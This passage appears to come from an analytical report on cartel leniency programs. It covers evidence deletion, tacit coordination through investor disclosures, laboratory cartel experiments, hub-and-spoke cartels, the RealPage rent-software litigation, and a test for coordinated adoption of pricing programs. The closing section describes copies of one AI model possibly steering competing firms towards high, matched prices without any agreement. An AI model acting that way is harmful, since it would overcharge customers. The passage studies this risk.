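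In a more recent case, the European Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF) for deletions during a March 2023 inspection, part of its investigation of the fragrance industry (*Commission fines International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million for deleting WhatsApp messages*, 2024). According to Hausfeld's *Message deletion and proving infringements in a digital world*, a senior employee deleted messages exchanged with a competitor after learning of the investigation. IFF admitted this and helped to recover the data. The Commission set the fine at 0.3% of IFF's turnover, then halved it for cooperation. Companies had paid fines for misconduct during inspections before, but Steptoe's *High cost of obstruction and benefits of cooperation* describes this as the first case to centre on deleted social-media messages.

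An employee who deletes messages may have different interests from the company. A company seeking leniency can save millions by handing over a message that would get the employee who wrote it fired. Offering the company leniency therefore does not necessarily give that employee a reason to keep the message.

Deletion may also fail to protect the company. Hausfeld, a law firm, notes that the person at the other end may have kept the messages, perhaps to seek leniency. If so, the company that deleted its copy still faces the evidence and may have to pay an obstruction fine as well.

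Cartel members can avoid all this by writing nothing down. In a 2004 judgment that Hausfeld quotes, a British tribunal observed that cartels may commit "little or nothing" to writing and that a single piece of evidence may be enough to prove a case. Messaging apps that delete everything after a short time come close to this, because they leave nothing to destroy when inspectors arrive. A 2024 British statute tries to deal with such practices by requiring firms to preserve relevant documents once they suspect an investigation is likely.

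The International Competition Network reported in 2006 that experienced investigators were finding fewer and fewer documents that directly proved an agreement. Cartels may have been writing less, hiding more or shredding earlier, but the report does not establish which, or whether leniency contributed. Leniency has most clearly affected written records of confessions. Aubert and colleagues note that leniency programs accept oral statements so that applicants do not create a document their customers could use to sue them.

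None of these cases shows that leniency caused a cartel to hide, destroy or stop creating records. Comparing the number of documents authorities find before and after a program begins would not establish whether leniency has this effect. Leniency applicants hand over records they have kept, and authorities are least likely to catch the cartels that destroyed their records most thoroughly. Fines, search powers and the ways people send messages have also changed since the first programs began.

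## Do firms turn to tacit coordination when leniency spreads?

Any member of a cartel can describe its agreement to an authority, even if nothing was written down. Firms could remove this risk by coordinating tacitly, without an agreement, which is usually lawful. If enough of them did so, a leniency program could break up many cartels without lowering prices much.

Bourveau, She and Žaldokas (2020), in *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism*, looked for a switch to tacit coordination in what American companies tell investors. They found that companies published more about their customers, contracts and products after cartel enforcement became tougher. Rivals could use this information to coordinate without meeting, though companies also have innocent reasons to publish it.

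### Talking to rivals through investors

U-Haul, which rents out moving trucks, shows how a company can address a rival in public. According to Bourveau and colleagues, the FTC accused U-Haul of trying to collude with its main competitor, Budget, in two ways. U-Haul's regional managers contacted their counterparts at Budget, and its chief executive used an earnings call, where executives present results to stock analysts, to suggest that Budget follow his lead and raise its rental rates. U-Haul also threatened to compete harder if Budget did not.

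A Budget manager who wanted leniency could have told the authorities about the private contacts, which they might never have discovered otherwise. The earnings call was already public, so reporting it would have given them almost no new evidence. U-Haul still took a legal risk by making the suggestion. The Sherman Act does not cover an invitation to collude on its own, but the FTC can challenge one under the FTC Act. It brought a similar case against Valassis Communications, which mentioned its competitor News America 13 times on one call in 2004.

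For firms coordinating tacitly, public statements to investors have some advantages over a price announcement in a trade magazine. Rivals have reason to believe them because auditors check company accounts and managers can be liable for false statements. Antitrust authorities are also limited in what they can do about this disclosure because securities regulators require much of it, though managers still decide how much detail to give.

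Companies can announce plans on earnings calls, and rivals can check what they actually charge by reading their sales contracts. American listed companies must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, where anyone can read them. In 2007 the fertiliser company Mosaic filed a contract to sell about 20,000 short tons of potash to Cargill's salt business. The contract listed the price per ton at five delivery points, from $203 in Savage, Minnesota, to $234 in Tampa, Florida. Companies can ask to keep such terms confidential. Molecular Insight Pharmaceuticals did so in 2009, and its published supply agreement has asterisks in place of the prices.

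Publishing prices hurts a company because other customers can use them to bargain. A company that stops hiding its prices therefore presumably expects some benefit in return, possibly easier coordination with rivals.

### What companies disclosed as leniency spread

The United States already had a leniency program, so Bourveau and colleagues studied the effect of leniency laws passed in other countries. Suppose American and Japanese manufacturers collude in both countries. Once Japan offers leniency, a cartel member can confess there, and American authorities and customers may then learn about it too. A Japanese law can therefore make collusion riskier in the United States.

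The researchers measured how exposed each American industry was to these laws. The exposure of industry j in year t is

Σₖ wₖⱼ Lₖₜ,

where wₖⱼ is the share of the industry's 1990 sales that came from imports from country k, and Lₖₜ is 1 if that country has a leniency law by year t and 0 if it does not. If Japanese imports made up 5% of an industry's sales in 1990, its exposure rose by 0.05 when Japan adopted leniency in 2005. Using 1990 shares throughout keeps later changes in trade out of the measure.

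The regressions compare each company with itself over time. They control for shocks that hit all companies in the same year and for changes in company size, profitability, industry concentration and import competition.

Authorities convicted more cartels in the more exposed industries. Between 1994 and 2012, a rise of 0.07 in exposure (about one standard deviation) went with a fall of about 4 percentage points in a company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells.

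The disclosure data cover 2000 to 2012. The contract data contain 414 observations, each covering one manufacturer in one year, and 60% of them include a request to keep some terms confidential. The coefficient on exposure is −3.66 (standard error 1.01), so a rise of 0.07 in exposure goes with a fall of about 26 percentage points in the chance that a company asks for confidentiality. After Japan's law, for instance, two American makers of storage devices stopped redacting their sales contracts.

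The researchers counted words such as "product", "service" and "customer" in the opening remarks of the chief executive and the finance chief on the earnings calls of 1,605 companies. These words averaged about 13 per thousand. The coefficient on exposure is 11.9, with a standard error of 5.2, so the same rise adds about 0.8 words per thousand.

Bourveau and colleagues also found that, in the industry most exposed to each new law, the law's adoption explains on average 19% of the variation over time in a company's redactions and 5% in how much its executives talk about products.

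They argue that a word or two can send a signal. That is true of U-Haul's call, but most uses of the word "customer" are not signals to anyone. Their finding that executives became more likely to name a competitor is closer to what U-Haul did. The contract results are stronger evidence, because a published price is useful to a rival whatever the company's reason for publishing it.

The evidence on timing is also stronger for the contracts than for the earnings calls. In a simpler test, the researchers compared companies before and after the main country supplying their industry's imports adopted leniency, and found that requests for confidentiality fell by 34 percentage points. They found no significant fall when they dated the law four years too early or used the country that mattered least to the industry. On earnings calls, however, the estimated increase was already 1.9 words per thousand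 in the year before adoption, compared with 2.2 in the year itself. The earlier estimate is too imprecise to show that the change began before the law. Companies might also have anticipated the law, since the press in many countries was discussing leniency at least a year before it arrived.

Disclosure rose more among large companies and in industries that were concentrated, sold similar products or had recent cartel convictions. Economists expect coordination to be easiest or most tempting in these cases. Most of the differences are only weakly significant, though, and when the researchers tried three other measures of exposure, 25 of 54 such comparisons were significant.

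### Other reasons to disclose more

If foreign leniency laws broke up cartels, companies may have told investors more to raise the money they needed to compete. Bourveau and colleagues reasoned that such a company would also reveal more about what it pays its suppliers, information that is less useful for coordinating sales prices. They found no significant change in redactions of supplier contracts. But the estimate is −1.2 with a standard error of 2.8, so the data cannot rule out a fall as large as the one for customer contracts.

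The researchers therefore also examined profits. A company's margins should shrink when information helps competitors raise money and expand, but hold up when it helps the industry coordinate. They describe the result as profitability falling only modestly at companies that changed their disclosure and substantially at those that did not. The regression, however, sorts companies by how much the other companies in their industry talked about products on earnings calls.

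It also shows a smaller difference than that description implies. When exposure rose by 0.07, margins fell by about 5.6 percentage points in most industries and still fell by about 3.4 points in the quarter of the sample where rivals talked most.

At zero exposure, margins were about 6 points lower when rivals disclosed a lot. The estimated benefit of rivals' disclosure outweighs this only when exposure is above roughly 0.19, a level that fewer than a quarter of the observations in the full sample reached. So the regression supports the idea that disclosure cushioned the effect of leniency laws, but it does not show that companies whose rivals disclosed a lot generally had higher margins.

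Bourveau and colleagues also considered whether companies disclose more to look innocent. Colluding firms might hope to discourage investigators from looking into their past, and honest firms might want to avoid being mistaken for colluders. Computers at the American antitrust agencies did download more company filings as exposure rose. Industries that disclosed more tended to have more cartel convictions afterwards, which is the opposite of what a company hoping to avoid suspicion would want. But companies may have disclosed more for this reason even if it didn't work, and the researchers accept that they cannot exclude this explanation. They also leave open the possibility that companies were trying to attract customers.

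Another weakness of the contract data is that companies have some freedom to decide which contracts are important enough to file. If a company stopped filing its most sensitive contracts, the remaining ones would need less redaction, and the company would appear more open even though it disclosed less.

Finally, exposure varies only between broad industries, and the conviction data cover about 20 of them. Bourveau and colleagues acknowledge that these industries are much larger than the markets in which cartels operate, and caution that their results do not show how common collusion is. A narrower study they cite, by Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden, found that airlines used public communication to coordinate capacity cuts on competitive routes. This supports the claim that firms coordinate in this way, but not that leniency makes them start.

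### What sellers do in the laboratory

Experiments let researchers observe cartels that escape detection and read their members' messages. In *Leniency Programs and the Design of Antitrust* (Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek, 2021), 140 students played sellers in two-seller markets. In every period, each seller chose a whole-number price from 1 to 10, and the seller with the lower price served the whole market. Before setting prices, the two could chat freely by computer if both agreed, but chatting counted as forming a cartel.

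Some pairs faced no authority, while others faced one that had a 15% chance of detecting a cartel each period and fined each member 9. A third group faced the same risk but could also report the cartel, and a seller who alone reported it escaped all or nearly all of the fine. Leniency delayed the average pair's first cartel from about the fourth period to about the ninth but did not significantly reduce the share of markets with a cartel.

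Under leniency, prices stayed high even after the authority caught a cartel. They averaged 3.40 in markets that had never had a cartel, 9.50 while a cartel was active, and 9.02 after a cartel was caught but before the sellers talked again. The last two averages are not significantly different.

Some sellers had planned for this. One pair agreed in the first period to charge 10 for the rest of the game, never to chat again and not to report, unless one of them broke the deal. They worked out that at worst they would lose 9 once. In 73% of the markets where sellers chatted under leniency, they agreed not to report if an investigation began, and in 35 to 40% they made some agreement about future communication.

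These sellers coordinated without talking again, but on terms they had already agreed in a chat. Each of them could still report that chat until the authority found it. After that, the rules of the experiment let them keep charging the agreed price without further risk. A real authority might argue that an unchanged price showed the old cartel was still operating.

Fonseca and Normann had already found a similar effect in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012). Sellers who could no longer chat charged significantly more than sellers who had never been able to. According to *Post-Cartel Tacit Collusion* (Chowdhury and Crede, 2015), the gain from communication was largest in markets with four sellers and faded with time.

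Chowdhury and Crede studied why tacit collusion follows explicit collusion, using 228 students as sellers in markets of three. In most versions, the sellers could agree on a price during the first ten periods but not during the next ten. Tacit collusion followed explicit collusion whether the sellers had faced no authority, fines alone or fines with leniency, and it was stronger after more successful cartels. In another version, moving the sellers into new groups when communication ended prevented the effect. These sellers could still remember the price they had agreed on, so tacit collusion seems to have depended on what sellers had learned about particular partners.

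In both of these designs that included an authority, agreeing to communicate was itself an offence, so sellers who talked had little reason to be careful about what they said. *The Leniency Rule Revisited* (Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen, 2021) instead made the offence depend on what sellers said. Three sellers could chat for a minute before each round from the second onwards, and a fourth participant acted as the competition authority. After a report or a random check, which had a 10% chance each round, this participant read the chats and decided whether the sellers had formed a cartel. The participant was paid for agreeing with a competition lawyer who later judged the same material. Sellers could therefore chat about harmless things, get to know each other and perhaps keep prices high without giving anyone evidence of an agreement.

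Sellers' chats were similar with and without leniency, although Andres and colleagues had expected sellers to be more careful under leniency, for example by mentioning prices less often. Sellers reported 10 of 44 cartels under leniency and 4 of 32 under fines alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The table compares this study's main results with those of Dijkstra and colleagues.

| | Fines only | Fines and leniency |
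|---|---|---|
| **Dijkstra and colleagues** (highest possible price 10) | | |
| Share of markets with a cartel, all periods | 38.5% | 25.0% |
| Average price, first five periods | 7.80 | 5.66 |
| Average price, last five periods | 8.32 | 8.21 |
| **Andres and colleagues** (competitive price 3, most profitable joint price 9) | | |
| Share of rounds with a cartel | 43% | 39% |
| Average price, all rounds | 6.70 | 6.59 |
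| Average price, rounds without a cartel | 5.68 | 5.74 |

The last row shows that prices were well above the competitive level even in rounds that the lawyer considered free of a cartel. Friendly chat may have helped the sellers coordinate without an explicit agreement, or an earlier cartel may still have influenced them. Leniency made no visible difference here, which counts against the idea that it pushes sellers from explicit to tacit coordination. But the experiment had only 50 markets and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

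Leniency was much more effective against cartels in earlier experiments that limited how sellers could communicate. Dijkstra and colleagues cite one by Hinloopen and Soetevent in which sellers could only exchange acceptable price ranges. Members reported 97% of cartels, and no cartel lasted more than one period. Free conversation seems to give sellers enough trust to resist the leniency offer, so they have less reason to stop talking and coordinate tacitly. If so, cartels whose members don't trust each other have the most to gain from tacit coordination but are also the least likely to manage it.

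### The cost of giving up the agreement

A firm that cannot ask its rivals about their plans has to guess, and Chowdhury and Crede's model shows how this uncertainty makes collusion harder. Suppose again that a firm earns 1 per period when all collude, α when all compete and η when it undercuts the others. Let σ be what it earns when it keeps its price high and a rival undercuts it, and let λ be the probability it assigns to the rival keeping its price high. If collusion ends for good once anyone undercuts, the firm keeps its own price high only if its weight on next period's profit satisfies

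δ ≥ [λ(η − 1) + (1 − λ)(α − σ)] / [λ(η − α) + (1 − λ)(α − σ)].

When the firm is certain that its rival won't undercut it, λ is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier condition, (η − 1)/(η − α). Suppose, for illustration, that η is 1.5, α is 0.5 and σ is 0.2. The firm then needs a δ of at least 0.5 if it is certain of its rival, 0.62 if it thinks there is a 50% chance of being undercut, and 0.77 if it thinks the chance is 80%.

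A history of successful collusion raises λ, which would explain why former cartel partners can keep colluding without communicating. The model also assumes that confidence fades with time since the firms last talked. Firms that have never colluded start with a lower λ and can raise it only through the prices they set.

Firms that coordinate tacitly also need one of them to raise its price first. That firm loses sales until the others follow, so each would prefer another to lead. Bourveau and colleagues cite work by Harrington in which firms all know that the others will match a price increase but still fail to reach the collusive price, because they have no shared understanding of who will lead, when, or to what level. A public statement like the one by U-Haul's chief executive can partly solve this problem, but rivals may misread it, and it gives them no private way to settle a dispute.

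The number of firms matters too. Chowdhury and Crede cite a study of the vitamins industry, which found that after authorities exposed the cartels, prices stayed at the collusive level in markets with two producers, but not necessarily in those with three or more. In the lysine industry, prices even rose after the authorities discovered the cartel. The producers may have learned to coordinate tacitly, but they may also have kept prices high to reduce the damages they owed. Customers often calculate their losses by comparing prices during and after a cartel, so high prices afterwards make the losses look smaller.

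The worldwide adoption of leniency laws raised conviction rates and generally lowered the gross margins of affected firms, according to Bourveau and colleagues' summary of *The Effect of Global Leniency Programs on Margins and Mergers* (Dong, Massa and Žaldokas, 2019). Bourveau and colleagues' own data show that producer prices also fell as exposure to these laws rose. Average margins and prices would not have fallen if all the firms whose cartels leniency broke up had switched to tacit coordination without loss, but some may have switched while others went back to competing.

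### Why counting cartels does not help

Data on discovered cartels cannot show how many firms switched to tacit coordination, because the number of discoveries depends on both the number of cartels and the share that authorities find. Suppose an authority finds 10% of 100 cartels in a year, or ten cartels. If leniency doubles the detection rate and halves the number of cartels, the authority will find 20% of 50, which is still ten.

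In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Miller inferred deterrence in the United States from cartel discoveries, an inference that requires assumptions about how cartels respond to a new program over time. Brenner did not find a similar effect in Europe in *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (2009), but the two results do not necessarily conflict, since the programs differed.

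Even if Miller is right that there are fewer cartels, there may not be less coordination. The members of the 50 missing cartels in the example could all have gone back to competing, or they could all be coordinating by watching each other's prices and earnings calls. The authority would record ten discoveries either way. The studies by Žaldokas and his co-authors are more informative here than any count of cartels because they look at prices and margins.

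Counts of leniency applications are also hard to interpret. Applications fell in many countries after the mid-2010s. Firms may have been deterred from forming cartels, which is the explanation authorities would prefer, or they may have become better at hiding them or switched to tacit coordination, which leaves them nothing to report.

Another possible explanation is that firms with immunity still face damages claims. A 2014 EU directive aimed to make these claims easier to bring. Its timing fits a decline in Europe, but that is weak evidence by itself because much else changed in the same years.

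Applications also depend on how many investigations the authorities open themselves. Dijkstra and colleagues cite figures showing that about half of American applications and about 70% of Dutch ones came after an investigation had begun, so an authority that opens fewer cases should expect fewer applicants. Totals that combine several countries can also mislead, because a member of an international cartel often applies to several authorities at once, and losing one such applicant lowers the count in each country.

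These explanations imply different things about prices and evidence. If leniency deterred cartels and their members went back to competing, prices should have fallen in the industries where cartels used to be common. If firms are staying quiet because they fear damages claims, the cartels and at least some of their records still exist, and protecting applicants from those claims could persuade more firms to apply. If firms have turned to tacit coordination, prices would also remain high, but a more generous offer would not produce more applicants, because the firms would have no agreement to confess.

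## Coordination through a common supplier, customer or pricing service

Competitors who want more than tacit coordination but are afraid to talk to each other can communicate through a third party. In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, the competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a common supplier, customer or service (the hub). *Hub and Spoke Cartels* (Londoño van Rutten and Buts) defines such a cartel as collusion between competitors that involves at least one member at a different level of the supply chain.

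Competitors (the spokes) have ordinary reasons to deal with the supplier, customer or pricing service they share (the hub). A toymaker can meet a large retailer every week without raising suspicion, and a contract between the two is usually lawful. The arrangement becomes a cartel when the competitors have an understanding with one another, which lawyers call the rim because it joins the spokes. American courts generally require proof of a rim before they treat the arrangement as price-fixing. Without that proof, they treat it as a set of separate contracts and weigh each contract's harms against its benefits.

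### How the rim forms

In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the cinema operator created a rim, or agreement among the competing film distributors, simply by naming all of them on each letter. At trial, the distributors did not call as witnesses the executives who had decided to comply with the letter, and the Supreme Court inferred that their testimony would have been unfavourable.

In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding against Toys "R" Us, which wanted to keep popular toys out of warehouse clubs that sold them more cheaply. Manufacturers' sales to the clubs were growing, and none wanted to give up those sales while its rivals kept selling there. Toys "R" Us therefore went from manufacturer to manufacturer, passing on assurances that the others would hold back too. It also handled complaints when a manufacturer saw a rival's toys in a club.

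Apple organised five large publishers in much the same way before it opened its e-book store in 2010. Amazon was selling new e-books for $9.99, which the publishers thought too low. Apple offered contracts that let publishers set retail prices, with caps that were mostly $12.99 and $14.99, but required them to match any lower price elsewhere. A publisher that signed would lose money unless Amazon accepted similar terms, and a single publisher could hardly force Amazon to accept them. Apple kept the publishers informed of how many others had signed. An appeals court ruled against Apple in 2015.

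The British case involved the toymaker Hasbro and two catalogue retailers, Argos and Littlewoods. A printed catalogue fixes prices for months, so each retailer worried that the other would undercut it. Hasbro's staff assured each that the other would charge the recommended price. In 2003 the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's competition authority, fined Argos £17.28 million and Littlewoods £5.37 million. A tribunal later reduced both fines slightly. Hasbro would have owed £15.59 million but paid nothing, because it had applied for leniency and its employees gave evidence against its customers.

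In all four cases, a spoke would have been foolish to go along without some confidence that its competitors would too. The hub had to provide that confidence, and the spokes could remember what it told them or keep a record of it.

### Who can testify about whom

If five competitors fix prices by meeting, each can testify about the other four, which makes 20 pairs of witness and target. If they instead never meet and deal only with a hub, which tells them nothing that would identify the others, each competitor can testify only about the hub, while the hub can testify about all five. That makes ten pairs, and the hub is the witness in five of them.

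The figures from the two-firm race show how this changes the incentive to report. Collusion is again worth 20 to each participant, the fine is 100, and the risk of conviction is 0.1 if nobody reports. Any report ends the collusion, but it raises the risk to 0.9 only for participants the reporter can testify about. Each participant thinks each of the others has a 5% chance of reporting, and those who report are equally likely to be first.

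A hub with five spokes then faces a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6% chance that at least one will report it. The hub's expected payoff from staying silent is 0.774 × 10 − 0.226 × 90 = −12.6, and the other values are calculated the same way.

| | Value of staying silent | Value of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a direct cartel of five | −8.5 | −8.6 |
| Spoke | 1.5 | −3.3 |
| Hub | −12.6 | −10.5 |

Members of the direct cartel are almost indifferent between reporting and staying silent. The spokes would rather stay silent, since only the hub can do them much harm, but the hub would rather report. The arrangement concentrates the evidence in the hub and makes it the most valuable defector, but the hub also has the most participants to fear.

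Real spokes usually know more than these do. The film distributors each held a letter listing the others, and the publishers' chief executives telephoned one another while they negotiated with Apple. All five publishers settled before the trial, leaving Apple as the only defendant, and some of their executives testified. An authority can also use one spoke's report to press the hub to cooperate. If the hub cooperates, the other spokes are as exposed as they would have been in a direct cartel.

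Hubs have their own reasons to stay silent. A supplier that testifies against its customers may lose their business, although that risk did not stop Hasbro from testifying. The American rule that bars ringleaders from leniency could also exclude a retailer that recruited its suppliers one by one. Prosecutors would then have to obtain the retailer's evidence through a plea or settlement, and the suppliers would have less reason to fear that it would apply before they did.

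A cartel can try to protect itself by telling the spokes even less, so that they have nothing to confess. But a firm that does not know whether its rivals have joined has little reason to raise its price, which makes the arrangement less profitable. If the firm joins anyway, a court may find no agreement among the spokes (the "rim"), so the arrangement is also less clearly illegal.

In Europe, a message from the hub can be enough to implicate a spoke. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing* (Harrington, 2024) describes the *Eturas* case, in which a booking website notified the travel agencies using it that it had capped their discounts. The Court of Justice held in 2016 that an agency aware of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice. The agency could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself, by reporting the practice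 to the authorities, or with other evidence, such as a record of giving bigger discounts. Every agency that read the message therefore had a reason to report it.

### Has leniency pushed cartels towards hubs?

Leniency might lead more firms to coordinate through hubs, since a spoke in the example has less to fear than a member of a direct cartel and less evidence to offer the authorities. There is very little direct evidence of this effect.

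*Hub-and-Spoke Cartels* (Garrod, Harrington and Olczak, 2021) is the fullest treatment of these arrangements and relies largely on case histories. In Harrington's summary of the book's account, a hub can help competitors settle on an outcome, check that they comply and punish those that don't. These services would be useful to a cartel even in a country with no leniency program. Londoño van Rutten and Buts base their typology on twelve cases. Such studies can explain how hubs operate, but because they draw on discovered cartels, they cannot show that leniency made firms choose hubs more often.

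The best-known cases suggest that firms had motives other than avoiding detection through leniency. *Interstate Circuit* predates the first American leniency program by almost 40 years. Toys "R" Us and Apple both had commercial reasons to organise their suppliers: Toys "R" Us wanted to hold back the warehouse clubs, and Apple wanted to enter a market without having to match Amazon's prices. To test whether leniency led cartels to use hubs, researchers would need to compare how often cartels used them before and after leniency arrived, allowing for cartels that authorities never found. Until then, the claim rests on an argument about incentives, which also implies that a hub may be the first to confess.

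### RealPage and its landlords

Pricing software has given competitors a new type of common supplier. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend rents to American landlords. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes the government's allegations and the terms of RealPage's settlement. The software used confidential data from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, to recommend a rent for each type of apartment.

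The department alleged two kinds of unlawful agreement, one to share this data and another to use the software to align rents. RealPage had signed a separate contract with each landlord, so the department needed to connect the landlords to one another. It alleged that RealPage and its customers knew what the software was designed to do and spoke of a rising tide lifting all ships. Competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at user meetings. The software had a "hard floor" and a "soft ceiling", both derived from competitors' data, so recommended rents could go above the ceiling but not below the floor.

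A landlord could have described its own contract, how it used the recommendations and what it heard at the meetings. RealPage could describe all of its customers' contracts and data, and how the program used them. Harrington notes that cartel members normally hide who belongs, while a software company's customer list is public or at least discoverable in a lawsuit. A pricing service therefore routinely keeps records that a cartel would try not to create.

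The settlement required RealPage to cooperate against the remaining landlords if it also settled with certain states. RealPage had to make at least 25 employees available for up to 100 hours of interviews, supply documents and testimony, and let the department inspect its code.

The filings listed on the department's page *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc* show the order in which defendants settled. Cortland, a landlord, settled in January 2025, on the day the government added landlords to the case. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 apartments according to Courthouse News, settled in August, and RealPage in November. Another landlord, LivCor, settled a month after RealPage had promised its help. The case was civil, so none of them was seeking immunity from prosecution, and companies settle lawsuits for many reasons, though the sequence looks a little like a race to confess.

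A federal judge approved RealPage's antitrust settlement with the Department of Justice in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid no damages to the government and admitted no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). Under the judgment, it can no longer use competitors' confidential data to generate a recommendation, with limited exceptions. It can train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old and do not come from current leases.

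Renters had filed their own lawsuits in late 2022 and early 2023, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. On 15 October 2026, the court approved settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and management companies. These defendants too denied wrongdoing, and the claims against RealPage and the landlords that have not settled continue, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. The settlements divide the money according to estimated overcharges, which range from 2% to 13% depending on the local market. Five attorneys general can still seek fines and injunctions, Koenig (2026) reported in July in *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

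The litigation has changed how the software works and produced a large payment, but no court has decided whether the landlords had an unlawful agreement.

### Hotels in Las Vegas and two new state laws

In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), guests at Las Vegas hotels sued several hotels that licensed the same program for recommending room prices, and lost. Sethi, in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, reads the appeals court's decision as holding that competitors who subscribe to the same service are only acting in parallel, which is lawful. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

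The appeal was narrower than that reading suggests, because the guests did not pursue their claim that the hotels conspired with each other, which a lower court had rejected. They argued instead that the licensing contracts, taken together, restrained trade. The appeals court disagreed because the contracts left every hotel free to ignore the program's recommendations and the guests did not claim on appeal that the program shared confidential data between hotels. The ruling therefore does not settle what would happen if competitors pooled their data, as the government alleges in its case against RealPage.

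California was one of two states that changed their laws in autumn 2025. Its AB 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. The law defines such an algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence prices. It also makes it easier to bring a case under the state's antitrust statute, since plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. They still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion, so a firm that merely subscribes to a pricing service has no violation to confess in a leniency application.

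New York's law took effect in December 2025 and applies only to rented homes. It covers software that collects information from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord breaks the law if it sets rents on the software's advice knowingly or with reckless disregard. A landlord could therefore report its own offence even if it knew of no understanding with other landlords, and the software company could identify the other landlords. RealPage challenged the law in federal court in November 2025 on free-speech grounds.

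### A test of whether firms adopted together

Without a message or witness, a court needs another way to tell whether companies that use the same pricing program are colluding or just chose a popular product. Adopting the program is weaker evidence of a conspiracy than the toymakers' boycott was. A toymaker that stopped selling to the warehouse clubs on its own would have lost money, while a hotel can profit from better pricing software even if no competitor buys it.

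Harrington proposes looking at how prices change as more firms adopt. In his model, a single developer sells a pricing program to a fraction θ of the many firms in a market. A firm that charges p while its rivals charge P on average sells

a − bp + dP,

where b is greater than d, d is greater than 0, and a measures the strength of demand. Demand varies around an average of μ, and each unit costs c to supply. The program can adjust the price as demand changes. Firms without it have to choose one price for all conditions.

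If firms decide independently, the most a firm will pay for the program is its profit with the program minus its profit without it, assuming the same fraction of its rivals adopt either way. The developer could raise the average price the program sets above the competitive level, which would benefit adopters because their rivals would charge more. But it would benefit a firm without the program even more, because that firm could undercut them all. The difference between the two profits would shrink, reducing the fee the developer could charge. The developer therefore keeps the average price at the competitive level, (μ + bc)/(2b − d), however many firms adopt, and earns its money from the program's response to demand.

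If firms agree to adopt only together, none of them can stay out and undercut the rest. Each compares its profit when the whole group adopts with its profit when nobody does, so the developer does best by maximising the group's joint profit, as a cartel manager would. A larger group has fewer outsiders to undercut it and can charge more. With costs set to zero, the adopters' average price is

2bμ / [2b(2b − d(1 + θ)) + d²θ(1 − θ)].

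Taking μ = 100, b = 1 and d = 0.5 as an illustration gives these average prices for adopters:

| Share of firms that adopt | Independent decisions | Coordinated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.7 | 71.5 |
| 50% | 66.7 | 78.0 |
| 75% | 66.7 | 87.1 |
| 100% | 66.7 | 100.0 |

An authority would regress adopters' prices on the adoption rate, across cities or over time, and treat a positive relationship as a sign of agreement. Rapid adoption alone would be weak evidence of agreement, because in the model independent firms will pay more for the program when they expect more of their rivals to use it, so they may all buy it without any agreement.

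Harrington points to German petrol stations, many of which adopted software from a2i Systems. A study by Assad and co-authors found that adopters charged more when more stations adopted. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had the software. The test is designed to detect this pattern, but the pattern does not establish that the stations agreed to adopt. Harrington's model has a single round of pricing, so it leaves out programs that learn over time to match price increases and punish cuts. Such programs could also raise prices as they spread, even if every station bought its copy independently.

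Harrington discusses several other weaknesses of the test. If firms with high costs adopt first, prices may look highest when adoption is low, which would hide a real agreement. If every firm has joined the cartel, including those without the software, prices may not vary with adoption. If only some adopters have coordinated, the test cannot identify which ones. A developer that knows about the test could design its program to pass, but it would have to accept a lower fee.

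He therefore offers the result as circumstantial evidence to use alongside other evidence, perhaps to help plaintiffs reach discovery. Sethi would go further and treat the design or adoption of an anticompetitive program as the element that turns lawful tacit collusion into an unlawful agreement. Courts could then order firms to stop using the harmful feature without regulating their prices, which answers one of the main objections to banning tacit coordination. However, a false positive would do more damage under Sethi's approach, because much more would depend on the result of the test.

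### One AI model, and no request to coordinate

At the far end of this range, several competitors each ask the same provider's general-purpose AI model what to charge. Each firm gives the model only its own data and whatever its rivals have published. No firm has asked for its rivals to be included, and no contract depends on how many firms sign up. The provider may not know that its customers compete. If the model tends to recommend high prices, or to recommend matching rivals' increases, the firms could charge more than they would if each had used a different adviser. Experiments with agents that share a model provide some evidence of how likely that is.

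A firm in this position could report that it uses the model, which would usually be lawful and might already be public. It could not report that the others had agreed to anything, and it might not even know that they used the same model. The provider would know much more, because it has the customer list and may have logs of each firm's queries. But unlike Hasbro or Apple, it gave no assurances and has no understanding to report. New York's law would probably not apply, because the model does not collect information from several landlords to advise them. California's definition might cover the model if it relied on competitors' published prices, but a plaintiff would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion.

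Harrington's theory is less useful for general-purpose models, because it concerns a developer that designs a program to sell to firms in one market. The provider of a general-purpose model has little reason to tune its pricing advice for hotels or petrol stations. If that advice happened to raise prices as more competitors used the model, his test could come out positive without any agreement.

Useful evidence would have to come from testing the model's behaviour, as Harrington suggests for pricing programs. One customer's confession would add almost nothing to the test results.

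## How AI agents coordinate without an agreement

If several competitors take pricing advice from the same AI model, their prices could end up high because the copies of that model behave alike. Agents have a shared disposition when they tend to act the same way in the same situation. The most obvious cause, though not the only one, is running on the same large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind chatbots. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found similar errors and strategic choices in LLMs from different companies. However, two copies of one model can behave quite differently if they have different instructions or see different data.

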